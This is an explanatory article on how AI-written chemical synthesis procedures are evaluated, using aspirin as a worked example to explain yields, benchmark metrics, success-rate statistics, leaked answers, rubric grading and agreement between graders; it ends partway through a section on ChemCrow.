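# How reliable are laboratory procedures written by language models? Success rates and evaluation methods in chemical synthesis

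## What a synthesis procedure contains and what it means for one to work

Chemical synthesis is the making of a chosen compound from more readily available ones. Chemists share instructions for doing this as written procedures in journals, patents and teaching manuals. In the past few years, language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to write such procedures, and some laboratories send the output to a robot. People who report that an AI-written procedure "works" may mean that a chemist read the text and found nothing wrong, or that somebody made the compound, purified it and weighed it.

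### Route, conditions and procedure

A route is the sequence of reactions that leads from substances a chemist can buy to the target compound. Conditions are the settings for one of those reactions, such as the solvent, catalyst, temperature and time. A procedure (also called a protocol or recipe) is the full set of instructions for carrying out one reaction, including the work after the reaction has finished, which is often the longest part. In Chemistry LibreTexts' *Synthesis of Aspirin (Experiment)*, a teaching recipe of fifteen steps, the first three make the aspirin and the other twelve separate, purify and check it.

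For a demanding account of what a procedure should contain, a good place to look is Organic Syntheses' *Instructions for Authors*. Organic Syntheses is a journal whose editors repeat every procedure in their own laboratories before they publish it, and they want far more detail than other journals do:

- the apparatus, down to the size of the flask and what is fitted to each of its necks;
- the amount of each reactant as a volume or mass, in millimoles (a count of molecules) and in equivalents (the ratio to the reactant that will run out first), with its purity and supplier;
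- the order in which the chemist adds things, how, and over how long;
- the temperature in degrees, preferably measured inside the mixture ("room temperature" is not enough);
- the reaction time, and a way to tell how far the reaction has gone;
- the atmosphere, since some reagents spoil in air or moisture and need nitrogen or argon;
- the work-up, meaning the steps that stop the reaction and separate the crude product from the rest, with the volume of every wash;
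- the purification, for example by distillation or recrystallisation (dissolving a solid in hot solvent and letting it crystallise again, which leaves impurities behind);
- measurements that identify the product and show that it is at least 97% pure.

The editors want authors to measure purity on the same material whose weight they report. Otherwise an author could report the weight of an impure sample and the purity of a cleaner one.

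### Aspirin, and how to calculate a yield

The route from salicylic acid to aspirin is a single reaction, in which salicylic acid and acetic anhydride form aspirin and acetic acid. The conditions are an excess of anhydride, a few drops of strong acid as catalyst, and about ten minutes of heating. A full procedure, in Chemistry LibreTexts' *Synthesis and Analysis of Asprin*, starts with 2.0 g of salicylic acid and 5 mL of acetic anhydride in a 125 mL flask. After heating, the student swirls in 20 mL of ice-cold water to destroy the leftover anhydride, cools the flask in ice until crystals form, collects them by suction filtration, rinses them with cold water and recrystallises them from ethanol. The procedure doesn't include a protective atmosphere, an omission that is harmless here but would be a serious fault with a reagent that catches fire in air.

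Calculating the yield starts with the number of moles of each reactant. Salicylic acid weighs 138.1 g per mole, so 2.0 g is 14.5 mmol. The anhydride comes to about 53 mmol, more than three times as much, so the salicylic acid runs out first and limits how much aspirin can form. Each molecule of salicylic acid can give one molecule of aspirin, which weighs 180.2 g per mole, so the most any procedure can give from this starting amount is 14.5 mmol, or 2.61 g. If the student ends up with 1.83 g of pure, dry aspirin, the isolated yield is 1.83/2.61, or 70%.

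The weight of a product can overstate the yield if the product is impure. In a sample student report, *Aspirin synthesis from salicylic acid*, the student started with 2.009 g of salicylic acid, which can produce at most 2.62 g of aspirin, and collected 3.029 g of crude solid. That is 116% of the maximum, so at least part of the solid was something else, most likely water. After purification, 2.169 g remained, a yield of 83%. The report gives 86% because the student rounded the theoretical amount down from 14.5 to 14 mmol before dividing.

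### Four separate questions

A language model's version of the aspirin procedure could be good or bad in at least four ways, and we would learn little about the others by testing only one.

Whether a procedure is executable, meaning that it can be run, depends on who or what runs it. Both LibreTexts recipes tell the student to scratch the inside of the flask with a glass rod if no crystals appear. Any student can do this, but a machine that only moves liquids cannot, so the same text is not executable for that machine, however sound the chemistry. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2025), a review whose current version covers work published up to 4 September 2026, describes the same problem in research papers. Prose written for chemists often leaves the rate of addition to the reader, mentions the atmosphere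 several sentences too early, and omits the limits of the hardware.

A procedure can be easy to follow and still get the chemistry wrong. If the model had put the 20 mL of water before the heating instead of after it, anyone could have followed the instructions, but the student would have made little aspirin. Water turns acetic anhydride into acetic acid, and less than 1 mL of it is enough to use up all 5 mL of the anhydride. It is also easy to reject a sound procedure because it looks unfamiliar. One of the LibreTexts recipes adds the water straight after the heating, before any crystals have formed, while the other tells students not to add water until crystallisation is complete. Teaching laboratories use both orders, so a benchmark that scores a written procedure against a single known one could mark down a sound procedure.

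White crystals are weak evidence that the run produced aspirin, because unreacted salicylic acid is also a white solid that dissolves poorly in cold water and stays on the filter with the aspirin. The teaching recipes therefore add tests. Iron(III) chloride turns violet with salicylic acid but not with aspirin, and pure aspirin melts at 135–136 °C. The colour test can detect leftover salicylic acid, but the absence of violet does not identify the solid. To identify it, the student needs the melting point and, better, an infrared spectrum, which shows the groups of atoms in the molecule.

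A working procedure should also succeed in other laboratories, and chemists have an unusually good human baseline for this. The journal *Organic Syntheses* requires authors to run each reaction at least twice at the stated scale. An editor's laboratory must then complete at least two successful runs, with a yield no more than about 5% below the authors' figure. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of submitted articles between 2010 and 2016 because the editors could not reproduce the yield or the selectivity (the preference for the wanted product over its alternatives). These articles were written in exceptional detail by chemists who knew their work would be checked and who could advise the checkers. The checkers also frequently had to modify the conditions, and procedures that worked after such changes are not counted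 among the rejections, so the share that would have failed exactly as first written is probably higher than 7.5%. Since even careful experts' procedures sometimes fail in another laboratory, it would be unreasonable to expect a language model's procedures always to succeed.

A single run is not always enough to tell which of the four went wrong. If the student gets no aspirin, the procedure may be at fault, the anhydride may have absorbed moisture in the bottle, or the student may have filtered too early.

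### Language models, chemistry agents and self-driving laboratories

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It generates text by repeating this prediction, taking into account what it has already written. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) explains that developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it does what users ask. None of this requires contact with a laboratory, so a model can write a procedure that has the right vocabulary and structure but gives a wrong quantity.

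A chemistry agent is a language model placed in a software loop that lets it search the literature, do calculations, call chemistry programs or send instructions to equipment. Interviewed for *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research* (Smith, 2025), Gabe Gomes and Robert MacKnight of Carnegie Mellon University call a model "passive" if it answers only from its training and "active" if it works with tools and data. They warn that a passive model may hallucinate a procedure, inventing one that looks real. Tools help with this, but Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can pick the wrong tool, misread a correct result, or combine individually correct steps into an incorrect sequence.

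A self-driving laboratory combines robotics, laboratory automation and machine learning, so that the results of one experiment help determine the next. It need not include a language model. Kumar and colleagues cite a mobile robot that carried out 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts over eight days in 2020, choosing them with a statistical search method. When a laboratory that does include a language model reports a success, that success is therefore a result of the whole system, and further tests are needed to find out how much the model contributed.

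### Six levels of evidence

Kumar and colleagues sort claims about AI and synthesis into six levels. The right-hand column below applies each one to the aspirin procedure.

| Level | What it requires | Aspirin example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Textual plausibility | The answer sounds chemically reasonable | The text reads like a page from a laboratory manual |
| 2. Representation validity | The molecules and reactions, written in computer notation, are valid | The codes for salicylic acid and aspirin decode to possible molecules |
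| 3. Benchmark agreement | The output matches a labelled benchmark on a stated measure | Amounts and steps agree with a stored recipe |
| 4. Independent chemical validation | Expert review, rule checks, calculations or other tools support the claim | A chemist checks the amounts and the order of addition |
| 5. Prospective experimental success | Someone carries out the proposal successfully in the laboratory | A student follows the text and isolates aspirin |
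| 6. Independent replication | The result holds with other operators, equipment or laboratories | A second laboratory obtains a similar yield |

The main step is from level 4 to level 5, where the evidence comes from physical experiments rather than from assessing the written procedure. The lower levels are less cleanly ordered than their numbers suggest. Level 4 includes both a quantum-chemical calculation and a chemist's quick reading, which are not equally strong evidence. A close match with a recipe that thousands of students have used (level 3) may also deserve more trust than one reviewer's approval (level 4). Level 5 depends on how success is defined, because a trace of product detected by an instrument and a 70% isolated yield could both qualify.

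### Five levels of autonomy

The same review has a second scale, for how much a system does without people. At L1 (advisory) the system proposes actions, and a person selects and carries out every one. At L2 it can also call software and databases, but controls no equipment. At L3 the equipment runs machine-generated procedures while a person authorises key steps or handles exceptions. At L4 the system chooses and performs experiments by itself within a safe domain that people defined beforehand, using automated measurements as feedback. At L5 it can also revise plans, recover from failures and pursue goals in several stages with minimal human help, still under limits on safety, resources and access.

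Kumar and colleagues treat autonomy and strength of evidence as independent. A chemist who follows a procedure copied from a chat window is working at L1, but the result can reach the top level of evidence if other laboratories repeat it. A robot at L4 can run for weeks and still misidentify its product.

Level numbers are not equivalent across autonomy scales. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars, running from assisted operation to full autonomy. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), written for large shared research facilities, equates its Level 5 with the self-driving laboratory. Many laboratories called self-driving would be at L4 on the scale of Kumar and colleagues.

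### What a success rate means

Most bench trials end in a percentage, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success and out of how many attempts. Suppose a model writes 20 procedures. A chemist sets aside 4 as unpromising and runs the other 16. In 12 of them an instrument detects some of the intended compound, in 8 the chemist isolates it pure, and in 5 the isolated yield is above 50%. The success rate could be reported as 75%, counting any detected product among the procedures run (12 of 16), or as 25%, counting only yields above 50% among all the procedures written (5 of 20). Kumar and colleagues ask researchers to report failed procedures, attempts at recovery and human interventions for this reason, since a list of successes without the total number of attempts may leave out the failures.

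Even when both facts are known, a success rate from a small trial is imprecise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a success rate as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent trials. With 8 successes in 20, p is 0.4 and the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 19% to 61%. The chemist would need 80 procedures instead of 20 to halve the standard error.

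The formula is an approximation that works best when n is large. If 10 out of 10 procedures succeed, it gives a standard error of zero, as if failure were impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that even with 100 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For small samples, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for 10 successes out of 10, and 22% to 61% for 8 out of 20.

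The trials must also be independent. If half of the 20 procedures are variants of one well-known reaction, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test for language models. Running each procedure three times does not produce 60 independent trials, though it helps to distinguish a faulty procedure from a one-off failure in the lab. The formula also assumes that the 20 targets are a random sample of all the targets of interest. If researchers pick targets that they expect to be easy, the error bar can be correct for easy targets but does not apply to harder ones.

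## Benchmarks that compare a written procedure with a known one

Testing a procedure at the bench can take days, so most tests of AI-written procedures are done entirely on a computer. Researchers usually take a published procedure, ask a model to produce all or part of it, and measure how closely the answer matches. This makes it easy to test a model on thousands of reactions, and anyone who repeats the scoring gets the same number. However, a procedure that closely matches the published one can still fail, and a very different one can work.

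### How a published procedure becomes a test item

Chemists write procedures as prose, which a program cannot easily compare. Benchmark builders therefore start by converting the prose into a list of actions, each with an operation, a substance and its settings. The LibreTexts aspirin recipe becomes "add salicylic acid, 2.0 g", "add acetic anhydride, 5 mL" and so on. (Some languages of this kind are detailed enough to drive a robot.)

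Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, converted written procedures into lists of actions on a large scale at Microsoft to train QFANG, a language model that writes procedures. They took their reactions from Pistachio, a commercial database that draws on patents, and allowed 24 types of action, such as Add, Filter and Change temperature. OpenAI's GPT-4o first replaced every name for a substance with a single code, because a paragraph might call the same substance "the acid" and "compound 3". It then rewrote each paragraph as computer code with one function per action, and the researchers discarded any code that would not run. Finally, GPT-4o compared the finished list with the original paragraph, and the researchers kept the list only if GPT-4o reported fairly high confidence that both described the same experiment. Of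 4.4 million database entries, 2.1 million remained after an initial cleaning and 905,990 after the conversion.

The benchmark then hides some information about the known procedure, and the model has to supply it. To test QFANG, the researchers hid the whole list of steps and gave the model only the reaction equation, which shows the structures of the starting materials and the product. Other benchmarks hide one step or show all the steps in shuffled order. A program compares the model's answer with the hidden information.

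Any mistake in the conversion ends up in the answer key. If GPT-4o left out a nitrogen atmosphere specified in a patent, a procedure that correctly included it would lose marks.

### Overlap, edit distance and order

The most common text metric, BLEU, comes from machine translation. BLEU-4 looks at runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the model's text, works out what share of each also occurs in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for answers that are too short. Suppose the reference is "Heat the flask for ten minutes under nitrogen" and a model writes the same sentence with "air" as the last word. Seven of its eight words match, as do 6 of 7 pairs, 5 of 6 triples and 4 of 5 runs of four. The score is (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^¼ = 0.84, which is very high for an instruction that could ruin a reaction sensitive to oxygen. Another model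 might write "Under nitrogen, keep the flask hot for 10 minutes". This means the same as the reference but shares no run of three words with it, so it scores zero. (Over a whole procedure a flat zero is rare, but sound rewordings still lose marks.)

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of letters or whole actions into another. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

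The strictest measure of step order is an exact match. Kendall's tau, a less strict measure, is the number of pairs of steps in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a reversed one.

The aspirin preparation shows how these measures can mislead. The reference procedure has nine actions: add 2.0 g of salicylic acid, add 5 mL of acetic anhydride, add a few drops of acid catalyst, heat for 10 minutes, add 20 mL of ice-cold water, cool in ice, filter, wash with cold water, and recrystallise from ethanol. The table compares three invented answers with this reference. The first uses 0.5 mL of anhydride instead of 5 mL. The second adds the water before heating. The third doubles the amounts of both reactants and the water, heats for 15 minutes, adds the anhydride before the salicylic acid, and cools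 the flask until crystals form before adding the water.

| Answer | Similarity of actions | Kendall's tau | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little anhydride | 0.89 | 1.00 | Yield of 37% at the very most, with much unreacted salicylic acid |
| Water before heating | 0.78 | 0.94 | Little or no aspirin, because the water destroys the anhydride |
| Doubled and rearranged | 0.44 | 0.89 | A normal batch of aspirin, twice the size |

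Both measures put the only recipe that works well in last place. A metric that compared only the operations, not the amounts, would give a perfect score to the recipe with too little anhydride.

Real models make errors of this kind. In an example from *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o had to scale a gel recipe down from 5 mL to 1 mL. The original calls for 2.5 µL of TEMED, which makes the gel set, so the smaller batch needs 0.5 µL. GPT-4o gave 5 µL, which is ten times too much but differs from the correct answer by only two characters of text.

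### Writing a whole procedure from an equation

In *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions* (2021), Vaucher and colleagues trained models on patent reactions to predict the full list of actions from the chemical equation alone. A trained chemist judged more than half of the predicted lists adequate to run without human intervention. The result is encouraging for models much smaller than today's, but it reflects a chemist's opinion of the text, not a laboratory success rate.

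QFANG does the same task with a newer kind of model. Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it on patent procedures together with written reasoning about why each one suits its reaction. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and a program rewards the better ones by comparing each action with the one at the same position in the patent. A badly formatted action gets −1 and an action of the wrong type gets 0. An action of the right type gets 1 point, plus up to 1 each for its essential and optional settings. Other parts of the reward discourage surplus steps and stop the model from favouring the types of action that earn points most easily.

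People call such rewards "verifiable" because a program can check them, but here the program only checks agreement with the patent. For simplicity, the researchers let it mark a different but equivalent action as wrong. The program also compares steps by position, so one harmless extra step near the beginning misaligns every later step.

The researchers tested QFANG on the most recent tenth of the data, from patents published between July 2023 and June 2024. They compared it with GPT-5, which they gave up to three similar reactions and their procedures, and with a program that copied the procedure of the most similar known reaction.

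| System | BLEU-4 | Answers at least 50% similar to the patent | Answers at least 90% similar | Order of operations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest reaction | 39.1 | 30.2% | 1.0% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5 with three examples | 54.4 | 55.4% | 0.6% | 61.1 |
| QFANG (8 billion parameters), before reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 77.9% | 0.1% | 69.4 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 78.8% | 0.3% | 70.9 |

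QFANG leads on most measures, and reinforcement learning added about two points of BLEU. Contrary to the paper's claim, QFANG did not beat the other systems on every metric. Copying most often produced a near-identical match to the patent procedure, though such matches were rare for every system. Copying also beat GPT-5 on the order of operations. Many preparations follow the same routine of mixing, stirring, washing, drying and purifying, so a good score for order may partly reflect how standard the reaction is.

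The researchers also had GPT-5 mark each procedure out of 100 against the patent's version. QFANG scored 78.2 and GPT-5 with three examples scored 67.8. Patent procedures with harmless changes, such as a synonym for a solvent, scored 90.5, while those with one nonsensical reagent scored 39.1. This marking is much more sensitive to a single fatal error than BLEU is. The paper reports no laboratory runs, so neither kind of score can be compared with a success rate. The comparison with GPT-5 is out of date, since stronger general models have appeared in 2026.

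### Asking for one piece at a time

A benchmark can avoid comparing long texts by restricting the model's answers. In BioPlanner (2023), O'Donoghue and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology protocols as pseudocode, a list of commands that looks like a computer program. They then gave a model a description of the experiment and the commands available for it, and tested whether it could rebuild the list. A fixed set of commands removes the problem of synonyms, but it also gives away part of the answer by showing the model which operations the experiment needs. Sun and colleagues point out that reconstructing pseudocode differs from writing instructions that a person could carry out.

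*ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) breaks organic procedures into smaller questions. It has 7,306 tasks in six formats, made from 500 reactions. The model puts steps in order, judges whether a step is feasible at that point or whether a temperature or duration is reasonable, fills in a missing step, chooses between similar options, or explains the reason for a step. *Can Large Language Models Design Chemical Synthesis?*, a summary by Data Party THU, gives results for 18 models. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 70.3, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with 65.2. Filling in a missing step was the hardest format, and GPT-5.2 also scored highest on it, with 51.7. This format is the closest to writing a procedure, so the overall score probably overstates how well the models write procedures.

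Each reaction supplies 14 or 15 of the tasks, so Miller's warning about related questions applies. If the 7,306 tasks are independent, the standard error of GPT-5.2's score is about 0.5 points. If all the tasks from one reaction succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 500 trials and the standard error is about 2 points. The true standard error is between these two values. In the worst case, GPT-5.2's five-point lead over DeepSeek would be less than two standard errors of the difference, unless the analysis compared the two models reaction by reaction.

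The models built specially for chemistry did worse than the general ones. Accounts differ somewhat on how much extra training helps. According to Data Party THU, training on similar tasks made a small model with 9 billion parameters comparable to the leading closed systems, but Zhang and colleagues write that a gap with the strongest systems remained.

The closest parallel in biology is *BioProBench*, for which Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) made more than 550,000 questions from 26,933 protocols. In the January 2026 version, they tested ten models on about 1,000 questions per task. The best model at putting shuffled steps in order, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the whole order right 52% of the time. Its Kendall's tau was 0.81, so it usually had most pairs of steps in the right order even when the full sequence was wrong.

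In another task, the researchers planted small errors in correct protocols, for example by changing a number, and asked models whether a given step was valid. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 16% of the planted errors. DeepSeek-R1 caught the most, 66%, but nearly 40% of the steps it flagged were valid.

The models did worst at writing protocols. Liu and colleagues converted each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two steps as a match if their lists were similar enough. By this measure, every model left out more than half of the reference steps, and only 20% to 32% of the steps the models wrote matched one in the reference. The researchers attributed this to irrelevant or invented steps. Some of the unmatched steps may have been reasonable alternatives, which the metric can't distinguish from errors.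 All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

### Scoring the pathway and the numbers separately

A single score does not show whether a model got the general approach wrong or only the details. Zhang (2026), in *A Chemically-Aware Validation Framework for Benchmarking Large Language Models*, assesses the two separately for single-atom catalysts, which are solids with individual metal atoms spread over a support such as carbon. The general approach, or pathway, passes if the operations and main materials make chemical sense, and fails otherwise. The details get a score from 0 to 1. The temperature, time and atmosphere of the final heating each have a weight of 3, amounts and heating rates 2, and everything else 1. Each numerical value contributes its weight multiplied by 1 − |generated − published| / published.

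Zhang's worked example is an iron catalyst on nitrogen-containing carbon, with 14 details whose weights add up to 27. The published recipe heats the material to 900 °C in flowing nitrogen. The model's recipe heats it to 1000 °C in air, which would probably destroy the catalyst, because carbon burns in air at that temperature. Yet the pathway passes, and the wrong atmosphere lowers the detail score by only 3/27, so a recipe with no other errors would get 0.89. The model's recipe had other errors and got 0.51, which was among the model's better results. The model's average over the whole test set was 0.08.

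The abstract of Zhang's paper describes the difference between the two scores as a gap between sound concepts and imprecise parameters. This is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the scoring formula. A chemist who halved all six amounts in the iron recipe would make the same catalyst in half the quantity, but would lose 6/27 of the score. Comparing the ratios between the amounts would be fairer.

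Sun and colleagues also score parts of a procedure separately, then combine the scores into a reward for training a biology model. They score the number of steps, the order of the actions, and whether the actions, objects and settings match the reference. The score for the number of steps is cos(πd/2M), where d is the difference from the reference and M is 60% of the reference's length, rounded down. It falls to zero once d reaches M. Against the nine-action aspirin list, M is 5, so an answer with seven steps scores 0.81 and one with fourteen or more scores zero. The LibreTexts recipe, which has fifteen steps, would score zero for length even though it is a good procedure. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring exactly one action per step.

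### Leaked answers

Language models learn largely from internet text, which includes published procedures. A model trained on the known procedure may score well by reproducing it, and would then do worse on a compound that nobody has made.

Liu and colleagues split QFANG's data by date, which kept the test patents out of their own training data. But Qwen3, the model they started from, and GPT-5 both came out in 2025, so their original training could have included patents from 2023 and 2024. The researchers also sorted the test reactions by how closely they resembled the training data. All the models did worse on procedures unlike any in the training set, and QFANG's scores fell less steeply than GPT-5's. This is evidence against pure copying, but the original models may still have been trained on the answers.

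For *BioProBench*, Liu and colleagues changed the numbers in the text that accompanied some of their questions. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the models were not reciting protocols from memory. The check covered multiple-choice questions that came with the relevant text, and a model is more likely to rely on memory when it writes a protocol from scratch. The same team built an agent that searches their collection of protocols before it answers. Its answers included 62% of the reference steps, compared with 43% for the best model without the agent. On 108 questions from another benchmark, the search raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%, so much of the benefit may depend on how closely the collection resembles the test.

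The surest protection is to use unpublished results. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) did this in *onepot-Bench 0* with reactions from their company's laboratory. They gave 12 models the reactants, product and conditions of 640 reactions, half of which had worked, and asked which ones had. In seven of the eight common reaction classes tested, every model did worse than a simple statistical formula. In the eighth, which forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, Claude Opus 5 did better than the formula. The models also had to identify which of two catalysts had worked in 95 pairs of otherwise identical reactions, and none did significantly better than chance.

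These are poor results for recent models, but we can't infer from them how much leakage inflates other benchmarks. Predicting whether a reaction works is a different task from writing its procedure. The formula also had an advantage because Wang and colleagues fitted it to data from their own laboratory, while the models had no such examples.

### Patents mostly describe what worked

Chemists seldom write up reactions that gave nothing, and patents protect products that somebody has made. A benchmark built from patents therefore has few items where the right answer is that the reaction will fail. A model could score well on it and still write confident procedures for reactions that don't work.

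Two recent tests suggest that models overestimate how well reactions work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, had 14 models predict the yields of reactions with known results. Every model's predictions were, on average, higher than the yields chemists had measured. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. Wang and colleagues also found that most models, though not the Claude models, were too optimistic about which reactions had worked. Training on a record of successes would explain this, but neither study tested that.

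The record also contains plain errors. One of the databases used for *Crucible*, which a program compiled from patent text, lists palladium, a metal catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. Liu and colleagues removed 52,940 reactions from this database because the reported conditions conflicted, and another 24,536 because the question already contained part of the answer.

Even a correctly transcribed patent can be a poor reference. Liu and colleagues describe one in their training data that used about five equivalents of a reactive ingredient and gave a yield of 4%. For the same reaction, QFANG proposed 1.1 equivalents and added a catalyst. These changes may well be an improvement, but they would lower the procedure's score on a metric that measures overlap with the patent. Only running the reaction in a laboratory would show whether that lower score is deserved.

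### Many ways to make one compound

The newest scores, from November 2026, also come from *Crucible*. The models could use chemistry software, and they generally scored lower on tasks that left them more freedom. They scored 0.63 to 0.72 out of 1 at turning a written procedure into a structured list of components, amounts, conditions and work-up. They scored 0.25 to 0.45 at proposing reagents, solvents and a temperature for a reaction, with up to ten attempts. For that task, an answer counted only if every component matched the recorded one and the temperature was within 10 °C. They scored 0.03 to 0.31 at finding a whole route that matched the one in a patent, again with up to ten attempts.

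The text determines the answer in the first of these tasks, but a chemist could often defend several answers in the other two, so some of the drop must come from the scoring. Liu and colleagues examined the failed routes and found that both DeepSeek models, which scored highest on this task, lost marks more often for not matching the patent than for proposing an unusable route. Unusable routes were frequent for three other models, including two of the weakest on the task. The 14 models don't include the leading closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the figures may understate what is now possible.

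Scoring against patents also favours familiar chemistry because, as Kumar and colleagues note, a model can do well by learning the most common past reactions. Benchmark builders could reduce the penalty for unfamiliar answers by collecting several accepted procedures for each compound, but a new, sound procedure would still lose marks. The materials benchmark AlchemyBench uses a language model instead of a scoring formula to compare the two procedures and judge whether their differences matter.

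## Grading by chemists and by other language models

A chemist who reads a procedure can accept a sound alternative that a text comparison would mark wrong. But chemists often disagree with one another, and who wrote the procedure or how well it reads may influence their grades. Researchers therefore give graders written criteria, hide who wrote each answer and measure how much the graders agree. Many now also use language models as graders (LLM judges), because the models are much cheaper than chemists.

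### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes in detail how experts wrote rubrics for a benchmark of 750 life-science research tasks that OpenAI published in 2026. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had doctorates and industry experience. They gave each task its own rubric, with 25 criteria on average. Each criterion had to cover a single claim or decision, and a grader had to be able to mark it as met or not met from the answer alone. For aspirin, "adds the water after the heating" would be a good criterion, but "carries out the reaction and work-up properly" would cover two things and leave the grader to decide what "properly" means. Reviewers then checked that each rubric rewarded only what the question asked for. They also required either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of experts.

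A procedure can score well on a points-based rubric despite a mistake that ruins the synthesis. For example, an aspirin rubric might give 4 of its 20 points for adding the water after the heating, and the other 16 for the amounts, the catalyst, the filtration and other details. A procedure that adds the water too early but gets everything else right would score 80%. This is above the 70% pass mark in *LifeSciBench*, although the procedure would make little or no aspirin.

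One remedy is to grade an answer by its worst part. Guo, Kabeshov and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Chemists and AI*, used 120 routes in which chemists had scored every reaction from 1 (highly unlikely to succeed) to 5 (highly likely), and sorted the routes into good, plausible and bad by their lowest score. The lowest score is a better guide here than the average because one failed reaction is enough to stop a route. A route with four reactions scored 5 and one scored 1 would still average 4.2. They also trained a model to predict these classes. It classified 67% of routes correctly but recognised only 39% of the plausible ones, which mostly need some adjustment before they would work.

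### Blind comparisons of routes

In pairwise preference, graders compare two answers and choose the better one instead of scoring each separately. This avoids arguments about what deserves a 3 or a 4. However, graders can prefer one answer even when both fail.

Blinding means hiding from the graders where each answer came from. In a double-blind test, the people who run the test don't know either until the grading is over. Even with names removed, a grader may recognise a model's writing style. Routes drawn as reaction schemes are easier to blind than prose, and chemists used such schemes for two well-known comparisons before language models could plan syntheses.

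Segler, Preuss and Waller (2018), in *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, showed 45 chemists pairs of routes to nine molecules. One route in each pair came from the literature and the other from their program, which combined neural networks with a search method. The chemists chose the route they preferred and found more plausible, and showed no significant preference for the published routes. With only nine molecules, however, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The chemists judged sequences of reactions, without full procedures, and nobody carried out the program's routes in the lab as part of the comparison.

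*Computational planning of the synthesis of complex natural products* (Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts could tell published synthesis routes from those planned by Chematica, a program built on reaction rules that chemists had written by hand. The experts largely could not. The program's routes therefore looked like human work, but this does not mean they were good, since chemists also publish poor routes. The team also carried out three of the program's syntheses successfully in the laboratory, which is much stronger evidence for those three routes. The team did not test whether the experts' opinions could predict which routes would work.

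### Measuring agreement between graders

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the differences between procedures with the disagreement between graders. It has several versions. ICC(3,k) describes how reliable the average score of k graders is:

ICC(3,k) = (MS_procedures − MS_error) / MS_procedures

MS stands for "mean square", a measure of spread. Suppose three graders score four aspirin procedures from 1 to 5.

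| Procedure | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The four procedures' averages differ from the overall average of 3 by 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. MS_procedures is that sum multiplied by the number of graders and divided by the number of procedures minus one: 4 × 3/3 = 4.

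To calculate MS_error, we first subtract the procedure's average and the grader's average from each score, then add the overall average. Grader 3's score for procedure B gives 2 − 4 − 2 + 3 = −1. Six of the twelve results are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, so their squares add up to 6. Dividing this by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives an MS_error of 1. The ICC is then (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

An ICC of 1 means the graders agree perfectly about how the procedures compare, even if some graders are stricter than others. Grader 3 is two points stricter than grader 1 on average, but this doesn't affect the result. An ICC near 0 means the average scores are almost useless for judging which procedure is better. The ICC can be negative if the graders' disagreement is larger than the differences between the procedures' averages.

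Averaging the grades cancels some of the disagreement between graders, so a panel is more reliable than a single member. For the same table, the corresponding formula for one grader gives a reliability of (4 − 1)/(4 + 2 × 1) = 0.50.

### ChemCrow, where the chemists and the judge disagreed

ChemCrow is a chemistry agent that combines GPT-4 with 18 tools, such as literature search and a reaction planner. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning. Four chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion, and said which answer they preferred. They strongly favoured ChemCrow. According to Ramos and colleagues, its average accuracy score was 9.24 out of 10, against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone.

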